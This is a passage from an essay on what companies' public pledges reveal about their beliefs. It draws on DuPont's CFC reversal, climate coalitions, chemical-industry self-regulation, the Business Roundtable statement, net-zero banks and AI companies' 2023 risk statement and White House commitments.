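Suppose a company sells 100 units at a profit of $5 each. A safety rule adds $2 to its cost per unit and $6 to its rivals', which pushes the market price up by $4. The company now makes $7 per unit, so even if its sales fall to 80 units, its total profit rises from $500 to $560. In the CFC case, the losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have the same mechanism in mind.

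The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because they could then sell illegally without competition. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's alignment with environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy". An observer will have trouble telling the two motives apart, because bootleggers use the Baptists' arguments in public and one company can have both motives.

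DuPont also had a defensive motive. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that an environmental group had sued the EPA, and that the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Another restriction that applied only in the United States, like the aerosol ban, would have shifted business to European companies, so DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty whatever it thought about ozone.

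The scientific explanation is strongest for March 1988, when DuPont acted within days of new measurements. Even then, its executives knew that the findings would bring tighter rules, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted to announce first and take the credit. The commercial explanation fits 1986 better, because scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole, but both the market and regulators gave DuPont reasons to act.

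DuPont's managers could have acted for profit and also believed what their scientists told them, so we don't have to choose between these explanations to infer what they believed. The internal review and management's response to it suggest that in 1986 they thought growth in CFC production was dangerous but current production was not, and that by late March 1988 they accepted that almost all production had to end. The public call for limits adds little evidence, because with the same rivals and EPA deadline, DuPont would probably have made it even if its managers weren't worried. CFCs also brought in less than 2% of the company's earnings, which made the bad news easier to accept than evidence about smoking was for a cigarette company.

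DuPont's later conduct fits the same mixture. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a quotation collected by the Cry Wolf Project. That year it also fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. Then in October 1991 it brought its own CFC deadline forward to 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) attributed the change to United Nations findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. By then DuPont was also well advanced in making HFC-134a.

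### Wanting a law and settling for one

Political scientists have argued about a similar puzzle in the history of the American welfare state. Some prominent employers backed the Social Security Act of 1935, and Peter Swenson took this as a sign that some American businesses wanted it, partly because it would raise costs for their low-wage competitors. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson countered in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that the Depression had weakened business and made some kind of law likely, so employers who helped to shape the Act may only have been trying to limit the harm to themselves. They argued that scholars who treat such support as a real preference will overstate how much business likes social programmes and understate how often it loses.

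Swenson replied that many employers continued to accept the law after the emergency had passed, and that reformers had designed it with employers' eventual support in mind. David Broockman's *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012) examined the question for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Jacob Grumbach's *Polluting industries as climate protagonists* (2015) applied it to climate policy, and treated the polluters' support for an emissions cap as largely a strategic response to expected regulation.

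An invented example shows why a company's public support for regulation reveals little about its private beliefs about risk. Each number is what a company thinks an outcome is worth, including any value it places on preventing harm.

| Company | No law | Moderate law | Harsh law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant: every law costs it money | 0 | −10 | −40 |
| Profiting: the law hurts its rivals more | 0 | +10 | −5 |
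| Worried: the law costs it money but prevents harm | 0 | +10 | +5 |

If a harsh law is on the way, all three companies will campaign for the moderate one. Political scientists would call the reluctant company's support strategic and the other two companies' support genuine, since both prefer the moderate law to none. But only one of those two is worried about the danger the law addresses, so proving that a company genuinely wants a law doesn't prove that it believes in the danger.

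Researchers on both sides of the dispute look at timing. If a company starts supporting regulation only once a bill has the votes to pass, it is probably settling for a law it would rather not have. Timing is a poor guide when new evidence of harm makes companies more worried and laws more likely in the same year, as the ozone hole did. Internal records can be better evidence, because a planning memo may rank the possible outcomes as the table does, but few companies' files are open to researchers.

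The most useful check is whether a company keeps asking for regulation after the threat of legislation fades. A reluctant company should lose interest, while one that expects to profit from the law and one that believes the risk is serious should both keep asking. To tell those two apart, an observer would have to see whether the company still supports the law after Congress changes it to remove the profit but keep the protection.

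### The energy companies of 2007

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) allows that check, because the threat rose and then collapsed within about four years. Ten large companies, including DuPont, BP, General Electric and the utility Duke Energy, launched it in January 2007 with four environmental groups. They asked for a mandatory cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. DuPont told a House committee that it helped found the partnership and cited its 1988 decision on CFCs as an earlier case of acting on scientific consensus. It supported "a properly designed mandatory program". Like the 1975 pledge, that wording left each member free to object to the design later.

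The bill's design mattered because permits that the government gives away are worth billions of dollars to the companies that receive them, and a company that helps write the bill can argue for its own share. Companies also faced the prospect of rules they had not helped write even if Congress did nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled in April 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law.

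BP and ConocoPhillips, which joined USCAP soon after its launch, were also paying members of the American Petroleum Institute. The institute organised rallies against a cap-and-trade bill in the summer of 2009, after the House of Representatives had narrowly passed it. Belonging to both groups makes sense for the reluctant company in the table. Suppose a harsh law has a 60% chance of passing, and a seat in the coalition would make it moderate. The seat saves the company 30 if a law passes, so it is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the institute's campaign can also cut the chance of any law from 60% to 50%, the company saves a little more. Once the chance of a law falls to 5%, the seat is worth only 1.5, and the company will give it up if its dues and the harm from criticism total 2.

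In January 2010 the Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate seat, which they needed to break a filibuster. The following month BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP. ConocoPhillips complained that the bills treated oil refineries unfairly and neglected natural gas. The House bill did give refiners a far smaller share of the free permits than electric utilities. Still, the timing suggests that these companies had joined mainly to influence a law they thought was coming. A company that wanted an emissions cap, on the right terms, could have left because of the bills' flaws, but it could also have stayed and argued for better terms.

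The departures don't prove that the firms' support was insincere, because a sincere supporter may also leave once a bill seems likely to fail. Duke Energy, General Electric and Shell stayed, although by then they had little to lose by staying. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010.

Other companies gave up more for their position. In September 2009, while the bill was still pending, the utilities PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate legislation. Breaking with the country's largest business lobby is hard to explain as hedging, and suggests that they wanted a law. Exelon, however, was the country's largest operator of nuclear power stations, which emit almost no carbon. A price on emissions would have raised its competitors' costs and the price it could charge for electricity. Its departure is therefore good evidence that it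 preferred the law to no law, but reveals little about how dangerous its directors thought climate change was.

### Estimating interests from share prices

Lobbying reports seldom show which side a company took, so *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, uses share prices to estimate which companies that lobbied on the House's cap-and-trade bill would gain from it and which would lose.

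They relied on a prediction market, where people traded contracts that paid out if cap and trade became law. The contract's price gives the chance of passage as traders saw it from day to day. If a company's shares tend to fall when that chance rises, investors think the law would hurt it. The size of the effect comes from

effect of certain passage = unexplained change in share price / change in chance of passage

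Suppose the chance of the law passing rises from 40% to 50%, and a company's shares fall 0.3% more than expected from general market movements. Dividing that 0.3% by the 0.1 increase in probability gives a loss of 3% if the law were certain to pass, or $600 million for a company worth $20 billion. One day's figure would be mostly noise, so the method needs many days of trading.

Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, and that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. They put the expected climate damage from that lower chance at about $60 billion.

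Share prices reflect how investors expect a law to affect a company's profits, including any free permits they expect it to win. They can't show what directors think about the harm, but they help an observer decide how much weight to give the company's support. If investors expect the company to profit from the law, its directors had a reason to back it whether or not they were worried. If investors expect it to lose, the remaining explanations are that the directors were worried, feared a harsher law or wanted to look responsible. A company that only wants to look responsible loses little by backing a bill that is likely to fail, and failure was more likely because the opposing lobby was more effective.

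## Joint pledges checked against data: chemical plants, company boards and banks

Outsiders couldn't check what tobacco and oil companies had said until private papers came out. A joint pledge about conduct is easier to check if some companies in the same industry didn't sign it, because researchers can compare the signers with the rest. They have done this for a safety code for chemical makers, a statement by American chief executives about whom their companies serve, and a promise by banks to cut the emissions they finance. These comparisons are better at showing whether signers changed what they did than what they believed.

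### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

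The code listed over 100 management practices but set no emissions limits. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the code's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

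King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

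Members of the association were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and their plants were dirtier than similar plants owned by non-members. Members also improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster under the code than before it, while non-members' rate of improvement increased.

King and Lenox were cautious about blaming the code. When they compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up the clean-up,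 but weaker reason to think the code slowed it down.

### Who joins and who does the work

The difficulty is selection, because companies that join a pledge differ from those that don't in ways that also affect the result. Suppose a pledge has no effect, and plants with old equipment can cut emissions by only 2% a year while others can cut them by 8%. If old plants make up 80% of members' plants and 20% of nonmembers', members will cut emissions by 3.2% a year and nonmembers by 6.8%. The pledge will seem to have roughly halved the rate of improvement.

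Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical into the programme, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. In a sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

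That estimate is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the true effect could have been zero. The method also assumes that learning to clean up one plant doesn't make it cheaper for a company to clean up its others, which may not be true. But neither version found that the code had reduced pollution on average, and the largest reduction in the draft's range was only 2%.

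A company could also benefit from the code without doing much, because the public judged the industry as a whole. This is called free-riding, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it among the main obstacles to such codes. Suppose a clean-up costs one company 5 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 20 to its members combined. A company with 2% of the industry's sales gets 0.4 and will leave the work to others. One with 30% gets 6 and will clean up even if nobody else does. This calculation doesn't include how harmful the directors think the emissions are, so a small company's inaction reveals little about their beliefs.

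The programme does seem to have protected the industry's shared reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed.

Membership may also have made accidents rarer. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction.

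Members of Responsible Care apparently had fewer accidents but did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members. This makes sense if companies act mainly on harms that could ruin them. Another disaster like Bhopal might destroy the company responsible, while routine emissions mostly affect people living nearby. Researchers could therefore judge the pledge a success or a failure, depending on whether they measured accidents or pollution.

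### Bringing in outside inspectors

When reporters asked about this research in 2002, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, every member needed outside certification that it met the programme's requirements.

Certification seems to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. This is probably because an inspector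 who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, which it can do without emitting less.

Inspectors can achieve more when someone is ready to act on what they find. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A nuclear company that adopts the institute's standards therefore risks much more by ignoring them than a chemical company did under Responsible Care.

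### What 181 chief executives signed

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation". Its 1997 statement had put shareholders first, but in the new one 181 chief executives committed to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well. Researchers have studied what happened inside the signing companies more closely than they have for almost any other joint text, although the statement was about purpose rather than danger.

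For *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), the Harvard law scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signing companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said their board of directors had not approved it. Boards normally approve major decisions, so the two scholars inferred that the chief executives did not regard signing as a promise of major change. Nearly three quarters of the signers never replied, but companies that had consulted their boards would have had little reason not to say so.

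Morrison (2020), in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose*, defended the signers on behalf of the Society for Corporate Governance. She quoted the Roundtable's explanation that its old wording had not matched how members ran their companies, and its statement that it did not support "radical changes to corporate governance structures". If the executives were only describing what they already did, they had no change to bring to their boards.

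This is a reasonable defence of the executives' honesty, but it accepts the critics' main factual point, that the signers were not planning a major change. The two sides disagree about whether the companies were already serving everyone the statement named, and the lack of board approval can't settle that. Bebchuk and Tallarita themselves allowed that the signers might have thought their companies already met the standard.

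*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examines the 128 American public companies that signed the statement. It draws on over 600 documents to compare the companies' rules before the statement with those two years later.

| Evidence | What Bebchuk and Tallarita found |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for the board | 105 companies amended them, but only 9 changed the wording on the company's purpose; 57 kept an explicit commitment to shareholders alone |
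| Shareholder proposals about carrying out the statement | All 26 companies that received one opposed it; 17 said they already followed the statement's principles |
| Bylaws | Only one company's bylaws mentioned other stakeholders in a relevant way |
| Directors' pay | Companies commonly paid much of it in shares, and none tied it to the interests of other stakeholders |

Apple, for example, amended its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests.

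These findings are strong evidence that signing led to few changes in formal rules. But guidelines and bylaws mostly concern the board, and a company could treat its workers better without changing either. The study also left out companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether signers treated employees or communities better than other companies did. Scores for how well AI companies keep their commitments have the same limitation if they leave out companies that never made any.

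Two other studies did compare signers with other companies, and they disagree. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no evidence that signers treated stakeholders better before or after signing. In a 2020 draft, *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk?*, they reported that signers broke environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in the same industries. That counts against the defence that signers were only describing how they already behaved.

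Dammann and Lawrence (2024), by contrast, found that signers were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signers also had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Leaving Russia was costly and nobody had it in mind in 2019, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity for the statement. But the difference was small, and large, well-known companies may have faced more pressure to leave. The ratings are weaker evidence because making a promise can itself improve them, as the research on banks shows.

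### Lending by banks that promised net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was part of a larger group of financial companies that presented itself at the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set earlier targets, according to MIT Sloan. "Net zero" means adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than one removes. A bank's own offices emit little, so this promise is mainly about its borrowers. The bank can stop lending to polluters, lend more to clean projects, or press its borrowers to change.

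In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) checked banks' net-zero commitments against European credit registries, the official records of which bank lends to which company. Banks that had made a commitment did not reduce the supply of credit to the industries they had targeted or finance more renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely than other companies to set targets for cutting emissions, or to cut their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects, so they are much better evidence that little happened than a mere failure to find a difference would be.

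An earlier version of the study, published by the European Central Bank, shows that the largest banks and those already lending most to polluting industries were more likely to make these commitments. Among chemical companies, too, large and dirty firms had been more likely to join. Making a commitment also raised a bank's ESG rating, so a bank could benefit before changing any of its lending.

The same version reports that the banks did lend less to the industries they had targeted. But if a bank's loans to coal companies fall by 10% and loans from banks that promised nothing also fall by 10%, the promise has probably changed nothing, even though the bank could truthfully publish the drop as progress.

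The study's main limitation is that the alliance was only about three years old and its final deadline was 2050, so a bank might sincerely have planned to make most of its cuts later. Europe also has strict climate policies, which may have pushed every bank in the same direction, so that a promise could add little.

Banks elsewhere may have behaved differently. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) uses surveys of chief executives and heads of credit at 644 banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported greener lending practices than those that hadn't, and companies that borrowed from them were more likely to make green investments. The bankers described their own practices, which is weaker evidence than loan records, but the investment figures came from a separate survey of 4,719 companies. Banks that were already greener may have been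 more likely to sign, in which case signing would be a sign of greener lending but not its cause.

### The banks that left

Political pressure on the alliance grew in the United States. In June 2024 Republicans in the House of Representatives attacked what they called "decarbonization collusion". After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of America announced before the end of the year that they were leaving the alliance. According to Trellis, a sustainable business news site, the departing banks except Wells Fargo appeared to keep their own net-zero pledges.

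These departures reveal very little about what bankers think of climate change. The threat of investigations and lost business could lead even a bank whose directors worry about the climate to leave. Unlike BP when it quit the Global Climate Coalition, the American banks left within weeks of one another, after an election had changed the consequences of staying for all of them.

The separate pledges are ambiguous too. A bank that keeps its targets after leaving may still mean to meet them, or may have found that its own targets are easier to keep when no alliance can compare them with other banks' targets. Its later lending would help show which. Banks also remained under pressure after leaving. In January 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, cited the departures while threatening banks over their remaining climate commitments.

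### Insincere or unable

Omar Rachedi, an economist who discussed the European study at a conference in 2025, summarized its finding as roughly "greenwashing", or making a business look greener than it is. The study shows that the promises did not make lending greener, but "greenwashing" also suggests that the banks meant to mislead people. A signer may break a promise because it never intended to keep it, or because it tried and failed.

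The banks' unchanged lending is better evidence about their intentions than the unchanged emissions of their borrowers. A bank that presses a steelmaker to cut emissions may fail because the steelmaker can borrow elsewhere. But a bank decides for itself how much to lend, even when lending less would mean losing a profitable customer.

Chemical companies that signed the pledge could blame their equipment for slow progress on emissions. King and Lenox note that emissions often drop suddenly when a plant installs a new process or a device to clean its exhaust gases, then stay flat for years. If a company joined in 1990 and planned a new process for 1998, data ending in 1996 would miss the improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that companies that found pollution hardest to reduce tended to be the ones that joined. But if a company knew this about itself when it signed, it was promising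 something it did not expect to deliver.

Even clear evidence that signers were insincere would not show what they believed about the harm. A bank director might think that climate change will be catastrophic, expect other lenders to replace any loan her bank refuses, and sign a pledge she doesn't intend to keep for the sake of the bank's rating. Another director might doubt the danger but make every promised cut in lending because he expects coal companies to default. A study of their loans would find that only the unworried director's bank kept its pledge.

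The comparisons are also averages. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated in a draft that the code significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants, but a few companies may have meant what they pledged. An average over hundreds of signers can't identify those companies, though it does indicate how much to expect from a signer about whom nothing else is known.

### Two cheap checks on a new pledge

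These studies needed years of data, but they suggest two questions that an outsider can ask within months of a new pledge.

One sign of whether a company plans to change is who inside it had to approve the pledge. A promise that will cost a lot of money or stop a product normally needs the consent of the people who control the budget. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of chief executives who planned a major change would take the pledge to their boards for approval, and only 5% of those who planned none would. An observer starts with even odds that a change is planned. If the board did not approve the pledge, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the chance of a planned change falls to about 17%. If the board did approve it, the ratio is 16 and the chance rises to 94%. Approval means less where a board agrees to whatever a powerful founder wants. A company that already does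 everything in the pledge also has no reason to ask its board, so an observer should first check whether the company already complies.

The other question is what changed in the company's internal rules. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered it by comparing current guidelines with old copies saved by the Internet Archive, which anyone can do for documents that a company publishes. The most useful changes are ones that could alter a decision, such as who may delay a product or what executives must achieve to earn their bonuses. Checking companies that didn't sign also helps, since a new law may have made every company rewrite the same rule.

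Responsible Care shows that a company can pass the second check without keeping its promise. Its members took on a long list of practices, and their chief executives signed a progress report every year, but their pollution fell no faster than other companies'. New rules are therefore only modest evidence that companies will change their conduct. If the signers adopt no new rules, that is stronger evidence that they planned no change, unless they were already doing what they promised.

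## AI companies' 2023 and 2024 statements: the extinction warning and the pledges to governments

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. Two months later their companies made promises to the White House about testing and security. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, these companies and others promised to publish rules for when an AI model would be too dangerous to build. Outsiders can check the promises more easily than the warning, but they have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

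### One sentence and the people who signed it

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction warning as the *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because people found the most severe risks hard to raise. They also wanted experts to see how many others took those risks seriously.

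Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction warning as chief executives. The heads of two smaller companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed, as did two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. The list of signatories begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

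Individuals signed the extinction warning, with their job titles beside their names, but no company adopted it. Because people who direct the firms signed for themselves, the warning is more direct evidence of beliefs about risk than most coalition statements, though it is not quite one itself. Even so, one executive's signature doesn't show that the whole firm shares the belief. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed, but the following month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI that rivals humans in all areas.

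The one-sentence extinction warning contains no probability, date or policy. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, and signing didn't oblige them to do anything. How much an executive's signature reveals depends on what an executive who wasn't worried would have gained by signing.

### Sincere warning or advertisement

Some critics think such an executive would have gained a lot. A product that might end the world must be powerful, they argue, so frightening talk attracts investors and customers. They say it also draws attention away from the harm AI already does and from the products' embarrassing failures. Critics on the left made this argument popular, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI executives were spreading fear to capture regulators,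 though he worked for one of their competitors.

People who think the warnings are sincere reply that some of these leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. They add that most large technology companies gained enormously from excitement about AI, yet their heads dismissed the danger.

| Evidence | Prediction if the worry is sincere | Prediction if fear is marketing | What happened |
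|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | Before there was a product | When the company needed money or customers | Amodei debated the danger in 2013 and Altman wrote about it in early 2015 |
| Who gives them | People who have studied the danger, whatever they sell | Whoever profits most from AI | Academics and the heads of specialist AI companies warned; the heads of most technology giants did not |
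| What happens as companies grow | Warnings continue, unless beliefs or outside pressures change | Warnings stop when they no longer pay | Altman and Amodei sounded more hopeful in 2023 and 2024 |
| How companies treat present harms | They address them too | They avoid the subject | They made promises about bias, privacy and children in July 2023 |

Statements by the leaders of technology giants are the best evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole invented the danger. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. If fear sold AI, Huang had as much reason as anyone to spread it, since Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in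 the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

This evidence is weaker against the narrower claim that fear helped specialist companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money and recruit researchers, some of whom cared a great deal about safety. Meta already had billions of users and many problems with governments. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Looking worried may therefore have helped a start-up but hurt Meta. If so, the large companies' dismissals of the risk would reveal as little about their leaders' private beliefs as the start-ups' warnings do.

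The early warnings are harder to explain as marketing, Amodei's more so than Altman's. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was not formally founded until late that year, but he was helping to set it up by June. Its founders presented it as an organisation for making AI safe, so a reputation for worry was already useful to him. This objection does not apply to Amodei's 2013 debate. Neither episode shows what the two men believed when they signed the statement in 2023.

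Altman and Amodei changed how they talked about AI. In November 2023, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't expect AI to wipe everyone out. In a September 2024 essay, the only specific harm he named was disruption to jobs. In October 2024, Amodei published about 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

Some critics of OpenAI think Altman used fear to attract support and dropped it once it threatened profits. A worried executive with new investors, lawyers and regulators to satisfy might also have said less. Or both men may have become less worried after seeing chatbots mostly do what people asked. All three explanations predict a more hopeful tone, so the change is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. It counts against the simplest marketing theory, that frightening people always helps sell AI, because the warnings faded while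 the companies were raising more money than ever. Both men were calling for a slowdown by September 2026, so their public tone has been a poor guide to any settled belief.

Critics who call the extinction warning a distraction are making claims about both its motive and its effect. Even a sincere warning could crowd out news about biased hiring software. On motive, the press release called it "crucial" to address the harm AI was already doing, and the companies' promises two months later dealt mostly with nearer dangers. Those promises were also easy to make, but executives who wanted to keep present harms off the agenda would have had little reason to make them.

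The signers' histories are therefore better evidence of what they believed than their signatures. Amodei's history makes it likely that he was really worried, at least at the start. Altman's doesn't show whether he was, because at nearly every stage what he said about the danger was also convenient for OpenAI.

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the July text. Promises about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on the day of signing they covered no model already released. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulations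 on the same issues took effect.

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. None of the eight promises commits a specific amount of resources, though OpenAI separately promised that month to devote a share of its computing power to safety research.

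Even a company that thought AI was harmless would have had business reasons to sign, because it would still want its products to work and its secrets protected. In the text, the companies describe red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses, as "essential for building successful products". They also promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "core intellectual property".

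*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

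| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share it with the US government |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many passed because they made neither |
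| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Google and Inflection alone showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the lower figure for model weights in their abstract and the higher one in their results. The difference depends on whether Palantir, a data analysis company, gets full marks or none, but protecting weights is the weakest area either way.

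The questions were often hard to judge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Companies also graded themselves generously. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting.

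### Neglect or secrecy

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. They also had good reason to keep some of it private, because a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

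Secrecy is an especially plausible explanation for the low scores on weights, because stolen weights would hurt a company's own business. Suppose 90% of worried companies and 80% of unworried ones guard their weights well, and 30% of those companies in each group publish the details. Then 27% of worried companies and 24% of unworried ones would earn the point. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1 for a point and 0.96 for a zero, so an observer would learn almost nothing about a company's beliefs from either score.

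The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws. These rewards work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them. Even on protecting model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

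The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signers averaged 40.7%. Early signers also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September 2023 group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

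These two patterns overlap almost entirely, because the July signers were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, so signing early does not seem to have helped the one signer outside the Forum. Forum members are mostly very large companies or leading developers, with more staff to write reports and more models to write about. The Forum publishes technical guidance partly to help companies keep such promises. That guidance may have raised its members' scores, but this study doesn't show whether it did or whether the kind of company that joins would have scored higher anyway.

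The study also couldn't show what the pledge changed. It had no comparison group of companies that never signed. Its search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. Although the scores are useful for seeing which companies publish evidence of safety work, they are a poor guide to which leaders are worried.

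### What companies promised in Seoul

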